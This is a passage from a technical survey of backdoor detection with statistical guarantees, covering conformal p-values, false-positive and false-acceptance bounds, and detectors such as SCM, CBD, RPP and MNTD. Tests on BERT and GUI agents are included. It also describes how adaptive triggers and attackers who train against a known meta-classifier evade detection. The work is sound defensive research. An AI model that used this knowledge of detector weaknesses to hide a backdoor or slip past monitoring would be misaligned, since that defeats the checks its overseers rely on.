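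A defender who knows the trigger also knows the distribution of backdoored inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the score that detects the most attacks at a given FPR is then the ratio of the input's probability density under the backdoor distribution to its density under the clean one. Here, this ratio increases with γᵀΣ⁻¹*x*.

Deep networks are not linear, and real attackers don't necessarily use the most effective trigger of a known length. For practical use, Xian and colleagues therefore drop the part of the formula that contains the trigger and keep the distance from clean data. The result is the shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis (SCM) score, a version of the distance that Hu and colleagues use in SAFER:

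*s*(*x*) = (φ(*x*) − μ)ᵀ *M*⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ), with *M* = (1 − β)*S* + β(tr(*S*)/*d*)*I*.

Here φ(*x*) is the model's internal representation of the input, a list of *d* numbers, and μ and *S* are the mean and covariance of that representation over the clean set. The second term of *M* moves the variance along each direction towards the average variance, by an amount that β controls. This is needed because a small clean set gives a poor estimate of a large covariance matrix. In one experiment with the image network VGG19, the representation had 4,096 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 inputs would have no inverse and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance would be undefined.

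The proof of optimality no longer applies after this substitution. The ideal score measures how far an input's representation has moved in the direction of the trigger, while SCM gives high scores to unusual representations in any direction. A harmless but unusual input can therefore score high, and a trigger that moves the representation only a little can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of clean inputs.

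The FPR theorem also has a gap, because it assumes that the clean inputs used to set the threshold have the same score distribution as new clean inputs. Xian and colleagues compute μ and *S* from the same inputs that set the threshold, so those inputs tend to score lower than new ones. To choose β, they split the clean set, estimated the score on the larger part, and looked for a value at which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected no difference between the scores of the two parts, but such a test can miss a real difference. Using separate clean inputs for the score and the threshold, as Bates and colleagues do, would avoid the problem but leave less data for each.

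### The same bound, very different detection

The experiments mostly used image classifiers and a text classifier that are small by current standards. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), Xian and colleagues planted ten kinds of backdoor and repeated each experiment ten times. They report that the measured FPR agreed with the theoretical bound for every attack on both data sets.

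Detection, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), varied much more. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. The following results for GTSRB compare SCM with the entropy score from *STRIP*.

| Attack | AUC of STRIP | AUC of SCM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.99 | 0.99 |
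| WaNet | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| SIG | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| TaCT | 0.51 | 0.71 |

SCM separated WaNet's warped images from clean ones almost perfectly, even though the warping is too slight for people to notice. TaCT and Adaptive Patch belong to a line of attacks designed to make backdoored inputs hard to distinguish in the model's internal representation, which SCM uses to detect them. On CIFAR-10, SCM did better against TaCT, with an AUC of 0.92. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell from the FPR which of these rows applies.

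A detector with an AUC of 0.71 can perform very poorly at a strict threshold. Suppose clean and backdoored scores follow normal curves with the same spread. At an FPR of 5%, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 95% of attacks, and one with an AUC of 0.71 would catch about 19%. At the 99.3rd percentile, where the safety margin puts the threshold, these figures would fall to about 80% and 5%.

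β also affects detection. On GTSRB, the AUC for TaCT was 0.77 at β = 0.3 and 0.67 at β = 0.6. The smaller β preserved more of the signal in this experiment, but lowering β also makes the score depend more on a covariance matrix estimated from few inputs. Xian and colleagues call the differences minimal, which is true for most of their attacks but not for TaCT.

They also attacked their own score by penalising the Mahalanobis distance between clean and backdoored representations during training, and SCM still reached an AUC of 0.82 on GTSRB. For text, they used BERT, a language model from 2018, as a sentiment classifier. On short film-review sentences, SCM beat STRIP, but against the SOS attack it did worse than two simpler scores based on the same internal representations.

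### Most flags can be false at a low false positive rate

Bounding a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) doesn't limit the share of its flags that are false. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, a detector with a 5% FPR that catches 90% of attacks will be wrong in about 98% of its flags. An analyst would have to review more than 55 false alarms for each attack the detector catches.

In general, if a share π of inputs is backdoored and the detector catches a share *D* of them, the share of false flags in a large stream is approximately

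(1 − π) × FPR / [ (1 − π) × FPR + π × *D* ].

The next table keeps the FPR at 5% and detection at 90% and changes only how common attacks are.

| Share of inputs backdoored | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

Like the FPR, the AUC doesn't depend on the mixture of inputs, so a detector with excellent published figures for both can still overwhelm a security team with false alarms.

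If one input in 1,000 is backdoored and the detector catches 90% of attacks, its FPR would have to be about 0.01% for only 10% of its flags to be false. With the safety margin above and a violation rate of 0.05, the theorem would need more than 184 million clean inputs to guarantee an FPR that low. Under the beta distribution, about 30,000 clean inputs are enough to keep the FPR within 0.01% with 95% probability if the threshold is the highest clean score. Whether the detector would still catch 90% of attacks at that threshold depends on the trigger.

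A defender who can wait for a batch of inputs could instead estimate SCM on separate clean inputs, turn its scores into conformal p-values and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. This directly bounds the share of flags that are false.

### Guaranteed detection for some triggers

Bounding the FPR does not limit how many attacks the detector misses. Two other detectors are meant to guarantee detection as well, each under a stated condition on the trigger.

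*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tests whole models before deployment, so a false positive is a clean model that the detector reports as backdoored. The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds Gaussian noise to it 1,024 times and records how often the model chooses each class. It then averages these frequencies over the images and uses the largest average, called the local dominant probability, as the model's score.

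With four classes and a clean model, most noisy copies stay in the class of the original image, so each class receives about a quarter of the total and the score is near 0.25. Suppose instead that the model has a backdoor with a small trigger that makes it predict class 4. Images in the other classes lie close to their triggered versions, so noise may push 40% of their copies into class 4. If all copies of the class-4 image stay in class 4, the score is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

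To learn which scores are normal, the defender trains clean "shadow models" on a small clean data set, 100 of them in most experiments. The model under test triggers an alarm if its score is higher than nearly all of theirs. Xiang and colleagues prove that detection is certain if

Δ < σ ( Φ⁻¹(*r*) − Φ⁻¹(*t*) ).

Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any test image, measured as Euclidean distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. *t* is the alarm threshold. *r* measures how robust the trigger is to noise, meaning that the model assigns at least a share *r* of the noisy copies of each triggered image to the target class. If σ = 1, *t* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.95, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ up to 1.64. If *r* is 0.7 instead, the limit falls to 0.52. The theorem works because the noise around an image overlaps with the noise around its triggered version, and the overlap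 is greater when Δ is smaller.

This result is more useful for unknown triggers than an AUC measured on known triggers. If the detector raises no alarm, the defender can rule out every single-trigger, single-target backdoor that meets the condition, whatever the trigger looks like. However, the defender cannot know whether a real attacker's trigger would meet that condition.

In tests with random triggers of size at most 0.75, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, but only 40% on TinyImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs. On GTSRB, the detector found 90% of models with the BadNets square, which changes the image more than the random triggers do, but the guarantee covered only 15%. The guarantee did not cover WaNet, and the method could not detect it, because noise easily destroys the effect of its trigger. Xiang and colleagues argue that such a fragile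 attack would rarely survive noise in practice. SCM detected WaNet very well, so an attack that one detector misses may be easy for another to detect.

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for poisoned samples in a training set and remove suspicious ones before training the final model. They first train a preliminary model on the suspect data. They then make noisy copies of each sample, three by default, and measure the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the copies. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so a small change is suspicious. They set the threshold using the changes measured on a set of clean samples.

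Lin and colleagues bound the false-positive rate at α + 1/(*n* + 1), where α is the detection target and *n* is the number of clean samples. With their usual values of α = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 6%. It holds on average over calibration sets, although they state it in their theorem for the particular set in use.

Their detection theorem states that the method is certain to detect triggers above a given size, whereas Xiang and colleagues guarantee detection of triggers below a given size. The newer theorem has a weaker proof, which assumes that the triggered sample's score is below a limit and deduces that the trigger must exceed the stated size. This shows that exceeding that size is necessary for detection, but not that it is sufficient, so a large trigger could still go undetected.

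| | Xian and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they test | an input in use | a whole model | a training sample |
| Calibration data | clean inputs | clean shadow models | clean samples |
| Condition for guaranteed detection | none for real networks | small trigger that withstands noise | trigger above a given size, with a doubtful proof |

Rare attacks are also a problem when a company screens models. Suppose ten of 1,000 downloaded models contain a backdoor, and a detector with an FPR of 6% finds all ten. It will also flag about 59 of the 990 clean models, so more than four in five of its alarms will be false.

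### When the clean data are the wrong clean data

All these bounds assume that the calibration data behave like the clean cases the detector will be used on. Lin and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail badly. At α = 0.05, with 100 calibration samples and BadNets triggers, the reported FPR ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.0% to 31.2% on TinyImageNet, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the highest rates, because if the calibration and test samples were exchangeable, the probability of an FPR above 20% would be about one in 50,000.

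The mixture of classes may be part of the cause. Lin and colleagues made some classes up to 200 times larger than others, and a model trained on such data favours the largest class. Clean images of that class may keep their label under noise so consistently that they look poisoned compared with a calibration set whose classes are equal in size. In a further experiment with BadNets triggers, where the calibration set had the same class mixture as the training data, the highest FPR on TinyImageNet was 4.7%.

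Matching the classes did not solve the problem for other triggers. On CIFAR-10, the FPR with a matched calibration set was still 23.0% for WaNet, and even with equal class sizes it was 19.6% for the Narcissus attack. Another likely cause is that the preliminary model has trained on the samples under inspection but not on the calibration samples. Models are usually more confident about data they have seen, so clean training samples may change less under noise than clean samples from outside the training set. If so, more calibration data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative calibration samples may cause uneven false-positive rates across classes, especially for underrepresented groups.

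The mismatch can also make the detector miss attacks. The shadow models of Xiang and colleagues are trained on less data than the models under test, and some of them get unusually high scores even though they are clean. This raises the alarm threshold. The FPR theorem allows for this by assuming that shadow models tend to score higher than other clean models, which was true on all four data sets in their experiments.

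To recover some of the lost detections, Xiang and colleagues discard the highest shadow scores as outliers, which weakens the bound. With α = 0.05 and a fifth of the scores discarded, the bound on the FPR approaches 24% as the number of shadow models grows. On CIFAR-10, the detector with this setting wrongly flagged 25% of clean models and found 75% of models with a BadNets trigger. When the shadow models were trained on only 100 images per class, the detector flagged no clean CIFAR-10 models but found only 35% of models with a BadNets trigger.

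## Accepting inputs with the help of labelled attack samples

A defender can bound the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of attacks among accepted inputs, by taking "this input is backdoored" as the null hypothesis and comparing each new input with known attacks. Jin and Candès (2023) developed this method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for choosing job applicants and drug candidates, tasks that involve no attacker.

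### Conformal selection

A drug company may know how strongly a few thousand molecules bind to a target and want to choose which of many others to test in the laboratory. A machine-learning model can predict binding strength, but some of its highest predictions will be too high. Conformal selection uses any model's predictions to make a shortlist and bounds the expected share of unsuitable candidates on it.

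The null hypothesis for candidate *j* is that its unknown true value is no higher than a threshold *c*ⱼ. The calibration set contains *n* molecules whose true values *Y*ᵢ the company has measured. In the simplest version, each of them gets the score *V*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ − μ(*X*ᵢ), where μ(*X*ᵢ) is the model's prediction. The true value of a new candidate is unknown, so the threshold takes its place, and the score is *c*ⱼ − μ(*X*ⱼ). If there are no ties, the p-value is

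*p*ⱼ = (1 + number of calibration molecules with *V*ᵢ < *c*ⱼ − μ(*X*ⱼ)) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the model predicts 8. If the null hypothesis is true, the prediction is at least 3 too high. If the model overestimated 4 of 99 calibration molecules by more than 3, the p-value is 0.05. The company then runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) on all the p-values and shortlists the candidates whose null hypotheses BH rejects.

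Jin and Candès show why the last step is necessary, using a set of 41,127 molecules, about 3% of which are active against HIV. A simpler approach is to compute a set of answers for each molecule that contains the right one with 90% confidence, and to shortlist the molecules whose set contains only "active". About 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive, and even at 99% confidence, over 35% were. This can happen because the confidence level is an average over all molecules, including the many whose set contains both answers and therefore cannot be wrong.

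Conformal selection with a target false-discovery rate of 10% shortlisted 26.5 of about 8,000 test molecules on average, and 9.6% of those were inactive, but it found only 7.9% of the active molecules. With a target of 50%, the shortlist grew to 240 molecules and included 41% of the active ones.

The guarantee requires that, for each new candidate, the calibration scores and the score the candidate would get from its true value are exchangeable, given the scores of the other candidates. Random draws from one library of molecules meet this condition, but last year's job applicants may not, because those with documented results may have been better than average. Jin and Candès warn that reliable selection under such a distribution shift, "if not infeasible", may need more involved techniques.

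### The version for backdoors

Jin and Candès suggest an application similar to backdoor screening. A hospital could use a model to filter out low-risk patients so that doctors can examine the rest, and it would want to limit the share of high-risk patients among those filtered out. High-risk patients correspond to backdoored inputs and filtered-out patients to accepted inputs, so this share corresponds to the FAR.

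To compute the p-value here, the defender needs to calibrate on attacks alone. In the method above, the probability that a candidate is unsuitable and also has a p-value of at most 0.05 is no more than 5%. Among unsuitable candidates alone, the share with such a p-value can be higher, and it exceeds 9% in one of Jin and Candès's examples. For yes-or-no outcomes, they also describe a variant whose p-values are valid in the usual sense. It calibrates only on cases where the null hypothesis is true, which here are attacks.

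With *n*₀ labelled backdoored inputs that played no role in building the score, the p-value of a new input *x* is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration attacks that score at most *s*(*x*)) / (*n*₀ + 1).

A low score now gives a small p-value, which is evidence that the input is clean. The defender runs BH at level *q*, accepts the inputs whose null hypotheses BH rejects, and holds back the rest. If *m*₀ of the *m* inputs in a batch are backdoored, the FAR is at most *q* × *m*₀/*m*.

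The proof, adapted from one by Jin and Candès, handles one backdoored input *j* at a time. Suppose there are no ties, and let *R* be the number of inputs that BH accepts.

1. BH accepts *j* exactly when *p*ⱼ ≤ *qR*/*m*. Input *j* then adds 1/*R* to the share of attacks among accepted inputs.
2. For every other input, replace the 1 in the numerator of its p-value with a 0 if it scores below *j*. This lowers the p-values of those inputs and leaves all others unchanged. If BH accepts *j*, it also accepts every input that scores below *j*, so lowering their p-values, and setting *p*ⱼ itself to zero, does not change how many inputs it accepts. Call the number it accepts after these changes *R*ⱼ. Whenever BH accepts *j*, *R* = *R*ⱼ.
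3. *R*ⱼ depends on the *n*₀ + 1 attack scores, those of the calibration attacks and of *j*, but not on which of them belongs to *j*. If *j* is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, given the scores of the other inputs, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The probability that *p*ⱼ ≤ *qR*ⱼ/*m* is then at most *qR*ⱼ/*m*.
4. The average contribution of *j* is therefore at most (1/*R*ⱼ) × (*qR*ⱼ/*m*) = *q*/*m*. Adding this up over the *m*₀ backdoored inputs gives *q* × *m*₀/*m*.

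Only step 3 needs the calibration attacks to resemble the real ones. The other steps are arithmetic and hold for any scores.

When step 3 holds, the procedure also bounds the miss rate at *q*, because BH never accepts an input with a p-value above *q*, and a backdoored input has a p-value of *q* or less with probability at most *q*. This second guarantee is the more useful one when attacks are rare.

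The procedure also needs few attack samples. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n*₀ + 1), and BH can accept a share *a* of the batch only if this is at most *q* × *a*. To accept 80% of inputs at level *q* = 0.1, twelve calibration attacks are enough in the best case, where all the accepted inputs score below all twelve. By the equivalent calculation, flagging rare attacks with clean data took thousands of samples or more. With only twelve attacks, the actual miss rate would vary a lot from one calibration set to another, but a hundred or so would make it fairly stable. Collecting enough attacks is therefore a minor problem compared with finding ones that resemble future attacks.

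### When the real attacks score lower

An example with very large samples shows how much depends on that resemblance. Clean inputs' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the calibration attacks' scores follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Backdoored inputs make up 20% of incoming inputs, and the BH level is 0.1.

Jin and Candès show that the BH cut-off approaches a fixed value as the calibration set and the batch grow. Here it is the highest score *c* for which

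Φ(*c* − 4) ≤ 0.1 × (share of all incoming inputs that score at most *c*),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The left-hand side is the p-value of an input that scores *c*. If the real attacks score like the calibration attacks, the share on the right is 0.8 × Φ(*c*) + 0.2 × Φ(*c* − 4), and the solution is *c* = 2.60. The defender then accepts 99.5% of clean inputs and 8% of attacks. Of 10,000 inputs, BH accepts 7,963 clean ones and 163 attacks, so the FAR is 2%, exactly the level of 0.1 times the 20% share of attacks.

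The next table shows what happens if the defender keeps the same calibration set but the real attacks have a different trigger and a lower average score.

| Mean score of real attacks | Cut-off | Clean inputs accepted | Attacks accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as calibrated) | 2.60 | 99.5% | 8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.64 | 99.6% | 36% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 75% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 2.70 | 99.7% | 89% | 18.2% |
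| 0 | 2.72 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 20.0% |

The FAR exceeds 10% once the mean drops below about 2.8. The miss rate exceeds its own 10% bound at a much higher mean and is 36% at a mean of 3. At a mean of 1.5, BH accepts 1,771 of 2,000 attacks, and the FAR is nearly the same as if the defender had accepted every input.

This failure is not visible in the output. BH accepts 97.4% of inputs when the real attacks have a mean of 1.5. It would accept the same percentage, with the same cut-off, if only 2.5% of inputs were backdoored and all of them were of the familiar kind. A defender who sees that percentage could reasonably conclude that there were few attacks.

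A comparison with a clean sample would show that something is wrong, because about 13% of this batch scores above 1.645, compared with only 5% of clean inputs. But it would not show which inputs to hold back. If the defender ran BH at the same level with "clean" as the null hypothesis, the detector would catch only about 7% of these attacks. Its guarantee would still hold, with clean inputs making up 8% of the flagged inputs.

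If the real attacks instead score higher than the calibration attacks, the real attacks' p-values are larger than necessary, and the bound still holds when the inputs are independent. Jin and Candès use the same reasoning when they replace a candidate's unknown value with the threshold, which can only make an unsuitable candidate's p-value larger. A cautious defender could therefore calibrate on attacks that are especially hard to detect.

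This caution makes the defender reject most clean inputs. If the calibration attacks and the real attacks both have a mean of 1.5, the FAR is again 2%, but the cut-off falls to about −0.42 and the defender accepts only 34% of clean inputs. If the real attacks are easier to detect, with a mean of 4, the defender still rejects two-thirds of clean inputs. No service could operate like that for long, so in practice the defender has to guess how hard future attacks will be to detect.

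### Adding clean samples to the calibration set

Jin and Candès's main method calibrates on a random sample of all cases, not only those where the null hypothesis is true. With a suitable score, its p-value is the variant's p-value multiplied by (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is now the size of the whole calibration set. The smaller p-values lengthen the shortlist. On the HIV data the difference was slight, 26.5 molecules against 24.8, because about 97% of the molecules were inactive, which made the factor close to one.

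For backdoors the factor could be much smaller. If 200 of 1,000 calibration inputs are attacks, it is about 0.2, so a BH level of 0.1 has the same effect as a level of 0.5 with the original p-values. In the example with matching attacks, the cut-off rises from 2.60 to 3.86. The defender then accepts 99.99% of clean inputs instead of 99.5%, but also accepts 44% of attacks instead of 8%. The FAR is then 10%, as the defender requested. A drug company benefits from using its full error allowance, but a defender who does so lets in many more attacks and hardly any more clean inputs.

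The main method also requires the share of attacks in the calibration set to match their share in real traffic. Suppose attacks make up 2% of the calibration inputs but 20% of the traffic. BH at level 0.1 then accepts every input, even if the known attacks are identical to the real ones, and the FAR is 20%. Since attackers can change how many inputs they send at any time, calibrating on attacks alone is safer.

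### Known mistakes as the calibration set

*Selective Labeling with False Discovery Rate Control* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same construction to decide which of an AI model's labels to trust. The null hypothesis of its method, Conformal Labeling, is that the AI's label is wrong. People label a small calibration set by hand, and the method keeps the cases that the AI got wrong. The score of a new case is one minus the probability that the AI gives to its chosen label, and the p-value is based on this score's rank among the scores of the known mistakes. If the AI is much more confident about a case than it usually is when wrong, the p-value is small and the method uses the AI's label. People label the remaining cases.

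The following results are for a target of 10% wrong labels among those the AI assigns.

| Data | Model | Error if the AI labels everything | Share the AI labels | Wrong labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-34 | 26.7% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (photographs) | ResNet-34 | 39.0% | 37.9% | 10.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 65.2% | 10.0% |
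| Stance on global warming | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.0% | 9.4% | 9.8% |
| Misinformation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.3% | 5.8% | 9.9% |

Accepting the AI's label whenever its confidence was at least 90% gave 4.8% wrong labels on ImageNet with ResNet-34, but 24.4% on the global-warming data with Llama. Conformal Labeling came close to 10% in both cases because it used known mistakes to estimate how reliable the AI's confidence was.

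The share that the AI can label depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. ResNet-34 on ImageNet and Llama on the misinformation data have similar error rates, but the method let ResNet-34 label a share ten times as large. Huang and colleagues also found that a different score for ResNet-34, the energy score, hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so few labels were accepted.

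The results are so close to the target partly because the method raises its thresholds by a factor of (*n* + 1)/(*n*₀ + 1), as Jin and Candès's main method does. ResNet-34 is wrong on about 27% of ImageNet, so this factor is about 3.7. Without it, the expected share of wrong labels would be at most about 2.7%.

Conformal Labeling works because its calibration mistakes are a random sample of the mistakes it has to catch. The same model makes both kinds on data from the same source, and nobody selects the mistakes for unusually high confidence. But an attacker may choose a trigger because it produces low scores. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the statistics work, but they don't test whether labelled attack samples represent the attacks to be caught, which is the most doubtful assumption for backdoors.

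### Accepting inputs as they arrive

Huo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Selection Under General Constraints via Predictive Inference*, consider decisions that cannot wait for a whole batch, such as whether to invite a job applicant to an interview before the other applications have arrived. They replace the p-value with an estimate of the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In the version for backdoors, this is the probability that an input with score *s* is an attack:

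*L*(*s*) = π₀ *f*₀(*s*) / *f*(*s*).

Here π₀ is the share of inputs that are backdoored, *f*₀ is the density of attack scores and *f* is the density of all scores. The method estimates all three from labelled data. It then accepts a new input if the average of *L* over all accepted inputs, including the new one, stays at or below the target. Huo and colleagues' method can also require the selected cases to differ from one another, which is useful for recruiting a varied group of people but has no obvious purpose in backdoor screening.

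If *L* is known exactly, this rule keeps the expected share of false selections within the target whenever the process stops. With estimated densities, Huo and colleagues claim only that it does so in the limit as the amount of data grows. In both cases, *f*₀ comes from known examples of the null hypothesis, which for a defender are known attacks.

In the earlier example, an input with a score of 1.5 has an *L* of 0.03 when *L* is estimated from the calibration attacks. If the real attacks have a mean of 1.5, the true probability is 0.43. The running average would therefore be far too low, and the defender would keep accepting attacks.

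Even when its estimates are perfect, the rule can also accept an input that is almost certainly an attack, because it limits only the average of *L* over the accepted inputs. Suppose it has accepted 99 inputs whose values of *L* add up to 1, and the next input has a 99% probability of being an attack. Accepting that input raises the average to only 1.99/100, or about 2%, so a rule with a target of 10% accepts it. A recruiter may be willing to risk interviewing a poor candidate when the others are strong, but an attack does the same damage however many harmless inputs came before it. A defender would therefore also need a limit on *L* for each input.

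### Using attack samples while testing for "clean"

A defender can use known attacks without calibrating on them. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) keeps "this input is clean" as the null hypothesis and uses known outliers only to improve the test. This bounds false alarms rather than the FAR, but the bound holds even if new outliers don't resemble the known ones.

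The most obvious way to use labelled attack samples is to train a classifier to separate known attacks from clean inputs, use its output as the score and calibrate on other clean inputs. The p-values are valid, but the classifier may learn only what the known attacks have in common. For example, suppose clean inputs have two independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Known attacks raise the first feature by 4, and a new type of attack raises the second by 4. A classifier trained on the known attacks relies only on the first feature. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 95% of known attacks and 1% of new ones. A score that measures the distance from the average clean input, without using any attack samples, catches about 87% of both.

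Liang and colleagues combine the two kinds of information in what they call an integrative p-value:

1. Train one model on clean inputs and use it to compute an ordinary conformal p-value *u*₀, which is small if the new input is unusual for a clean one.
2. Train another model on some of the known attacks and rank the new input among the rest to get *u*₁, which is small if the input looks unlike the known attacks.
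3. Divide *u*₀ by *u*₁. A low ratio is suspicious.
4. Compute the same ratio for every clean calibration input, and use the rank of the new input's ratio among them as the final p-value.

An input with *u*₀ = 0.02 and *u*₁ = 0.8 is unusual for a clean input and typical of known attacks, so its ratio is 0.025. If *u*₁ is 0.04 instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the input looks less suspicious. A new type of attack may have values like these, so unrepresentative attack samples can reduce detection. In the example with two features, the loss should be small, because most clean inputs look about as unlike the known attacks as the new attacks do, and the ratio still ranks both mainly by *u*₀.

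The final p-value is valid whatever the known attacks look like, because step 4 treats a clean test input the same way as the clean calibration inputs. Useless attack samples make the ratio a poor score, but they affect all clean inputs equally. The ratio in step 3 would not be a valid p-value by itself, since *u*₀ and *u*₁ come from the same input and generally depend on each other.

Known attacks can also help a defender choose among models. Liang and colleagues choose the model with the largest median difference in score between the known outliers and a pool of the clean calibration inputs and the test input. The choice doesn't depend on the order of the pool, so a clean test input remains exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Choosing the model that flags the most inputs would invalidate the p-values, and they show that it greatly increases false alarms. The median difference can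 also be used to find models that score outliers as less unusual than clean data, which can happen when a model trained only on clean data learns too simple a representation. Reversing the sign of the score makes such a model a good detector.

BH's guarantee does not automatically extend to integrative p-values. Each is computed from its own recalculated ratios, so the proof of positive dependence for ordinary conformal p-values does not apply to them. Liang and colleagues adapt a more complicated procedure that bounds the false discovery rate (FDR), though it sometimes detects fewer outliers than BH.

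They also prove that integrative p-values can detect more outliers than ordinary ones if the known outliers are informative enough. In a simplified large-sample analysis, this requires the average *u*₁ of clean inputs to be below about 1/ln(*n*₁ + 1), where *n*₁ is the number of known outliers. For 100 known outliers the limit is 0.22, while an uninformative model would give an average of about 0.5. A defender can check this condition on clean data before using the method, but the check provides no information about attacks of a new type.

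Liang and colleagues tested their method with six models trained only on clean data and six classifiers trained on both clean data and outliers. They compared it with two hypothetical competitors, each of which always used the best model of one kind, chosen using the true labels over 100 repetitions. On image data, the integrative p-values often detected almost as many outliers as the better competitor and sometimes more than either. The models trained only on clean data could be much better than the classifiers, especially when the data had many dimensions and one class was much larger than the other. Both conditions are likely in backdoor detection, where internal representations have thousands of dimensions and attack samples are scarce.

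## Collecting attack samples before the attack is known

Hu and colleagues call it infeasible to collect representative backdoor samples in advance. Whether they are right depends on what counts as representative. The proof of the bound on the false acceptance rate (FAR) requires only that a real attack's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration attacks' scores, so the triggers don't have to look alike. A rare word can be used to calibrate for a Biblical style, or the reverse, if the detector gives both the same range of scores. Visual similarity isn't enough if the scores differ, as when one of two yellow squares scores much lower than the other.

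The defender also has to measure these scores on a model that contains the matching backdoor, because pasting a known trigger into an input does not make it an attack on any other model. *IDEA* tested this on agents that operate graphical user interfaces. In most tests where an agent was shown the trigger of a backdoor it did not have, the detector raised alarms on about 1% of steps, close to its false positive rate. The main exception was an agent whose own backdoor used the same icon. It clicked the icon on 90% of steps, and the detector raised alarms on 90% of steps.

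A defender who wants attack samples must train backdoored copies of the model and hope that the real attack scores similarly on the real model. Scores can differ between models even when the trigger is the same. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the Mahalanobis distance detected 53% of movable-icon attacks on an agent with 3 billion parameters, but only 30% on another agent with 7 billion.

### Training on random triggers

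Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried to prepare for unknown attacks by drawing triggers at random. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor, and their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), decides whether a whole model contains one:

1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on a small clean data set, each from different random starting weights.
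2. Draw a trigger, a target class and a poisoning rate at random, poison the data accordingly and train a shadow model on them. Repeat this 2,048 times.
3. Feed the same ten query inputs to every shadow model and join each model's outputs into one list of numbers.
4. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these lists. Adjust the ten queries during training so that the lists differ as much as possible.

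A single formula generates all the triggers. It turns an input *x* into

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*((1 − α)*t* + α*x*),

where the mask *m* is 1 where the trigger lies and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. With α = 0 and a small mask, the trigger is an opaque patch. With α = 0.9 and a mask that covers the whole image, it is a faint overlay, and a pixel of brightness 0.5 under a white pattern changes only to 0.55.

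Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the original training data and the attacker 50%. The defender's shadow models were therefore poor, classifying 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test. The meta-classifier still reached an average AUC above 0.97 over nine combinations of data set and attack.

A version that used only clean shadow models did much worse on most tasks. Its AUC was 0.64 for patches on CIFAR-10, and it was no better than chance on film reviews. The random attack samples clearly added information that the clean models lacked.

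Xu and colleagues then tested the meta-classifier on attacks that step 2 could not have produced. The next table compares some of the results with the AUC on the same data for ordinary patch triggers or, for text, inserted phrases.

| What was new | Data | AUC, familiar attack | AUC, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-shaped trigger | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.894 |
| Watermark-shaped trigger | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.973 |
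| Trigger in three parts of a recording | spoken commands | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| "Yes" at the start and "oh" at the end | film reviews | 0.892 | 0.943 |
| Trigger shifts every class to the next one | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.986 |
| Backdoor that appears only after the user's own fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.928 |

The losses were small, and several new attacks were easier to detect than the familiar ones, likely in part because the new shapes changed many more pixels than the small patches in training, which covered at most 5 × 5 pixels. These results are encouraging, but the new triggers were still fixed patterns at fixed positions, and none was a writing style or a syntactic pattern. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that future triggers may not fit their formula and suggest adding such triggers to the random draw, which a defender can do only after someone has discovered the attack.

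Unsuitable clean data lowered the AUC more than any of the new triggers in the table. When the defender trained the shadow models on similar pictures from TinyImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, the AUC for patches fell from 0.920 to 0.834. In a separate test on pictures of cats and dogs, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90 for models whose architecture was missing from the shadow set.

An attacker can also design a backdoor unlike the collected samples. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the meta-classifier and added its output to the training loss of a backdoored model. The resulting models always evaded detection and lost almost no accuracy. To counter this, the defender can give the meta-classifier random weights that the attacker does not know and tune only the queries. The AUC then ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 against attackers who had trained their models to evade random meta-classifiers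 of their own.

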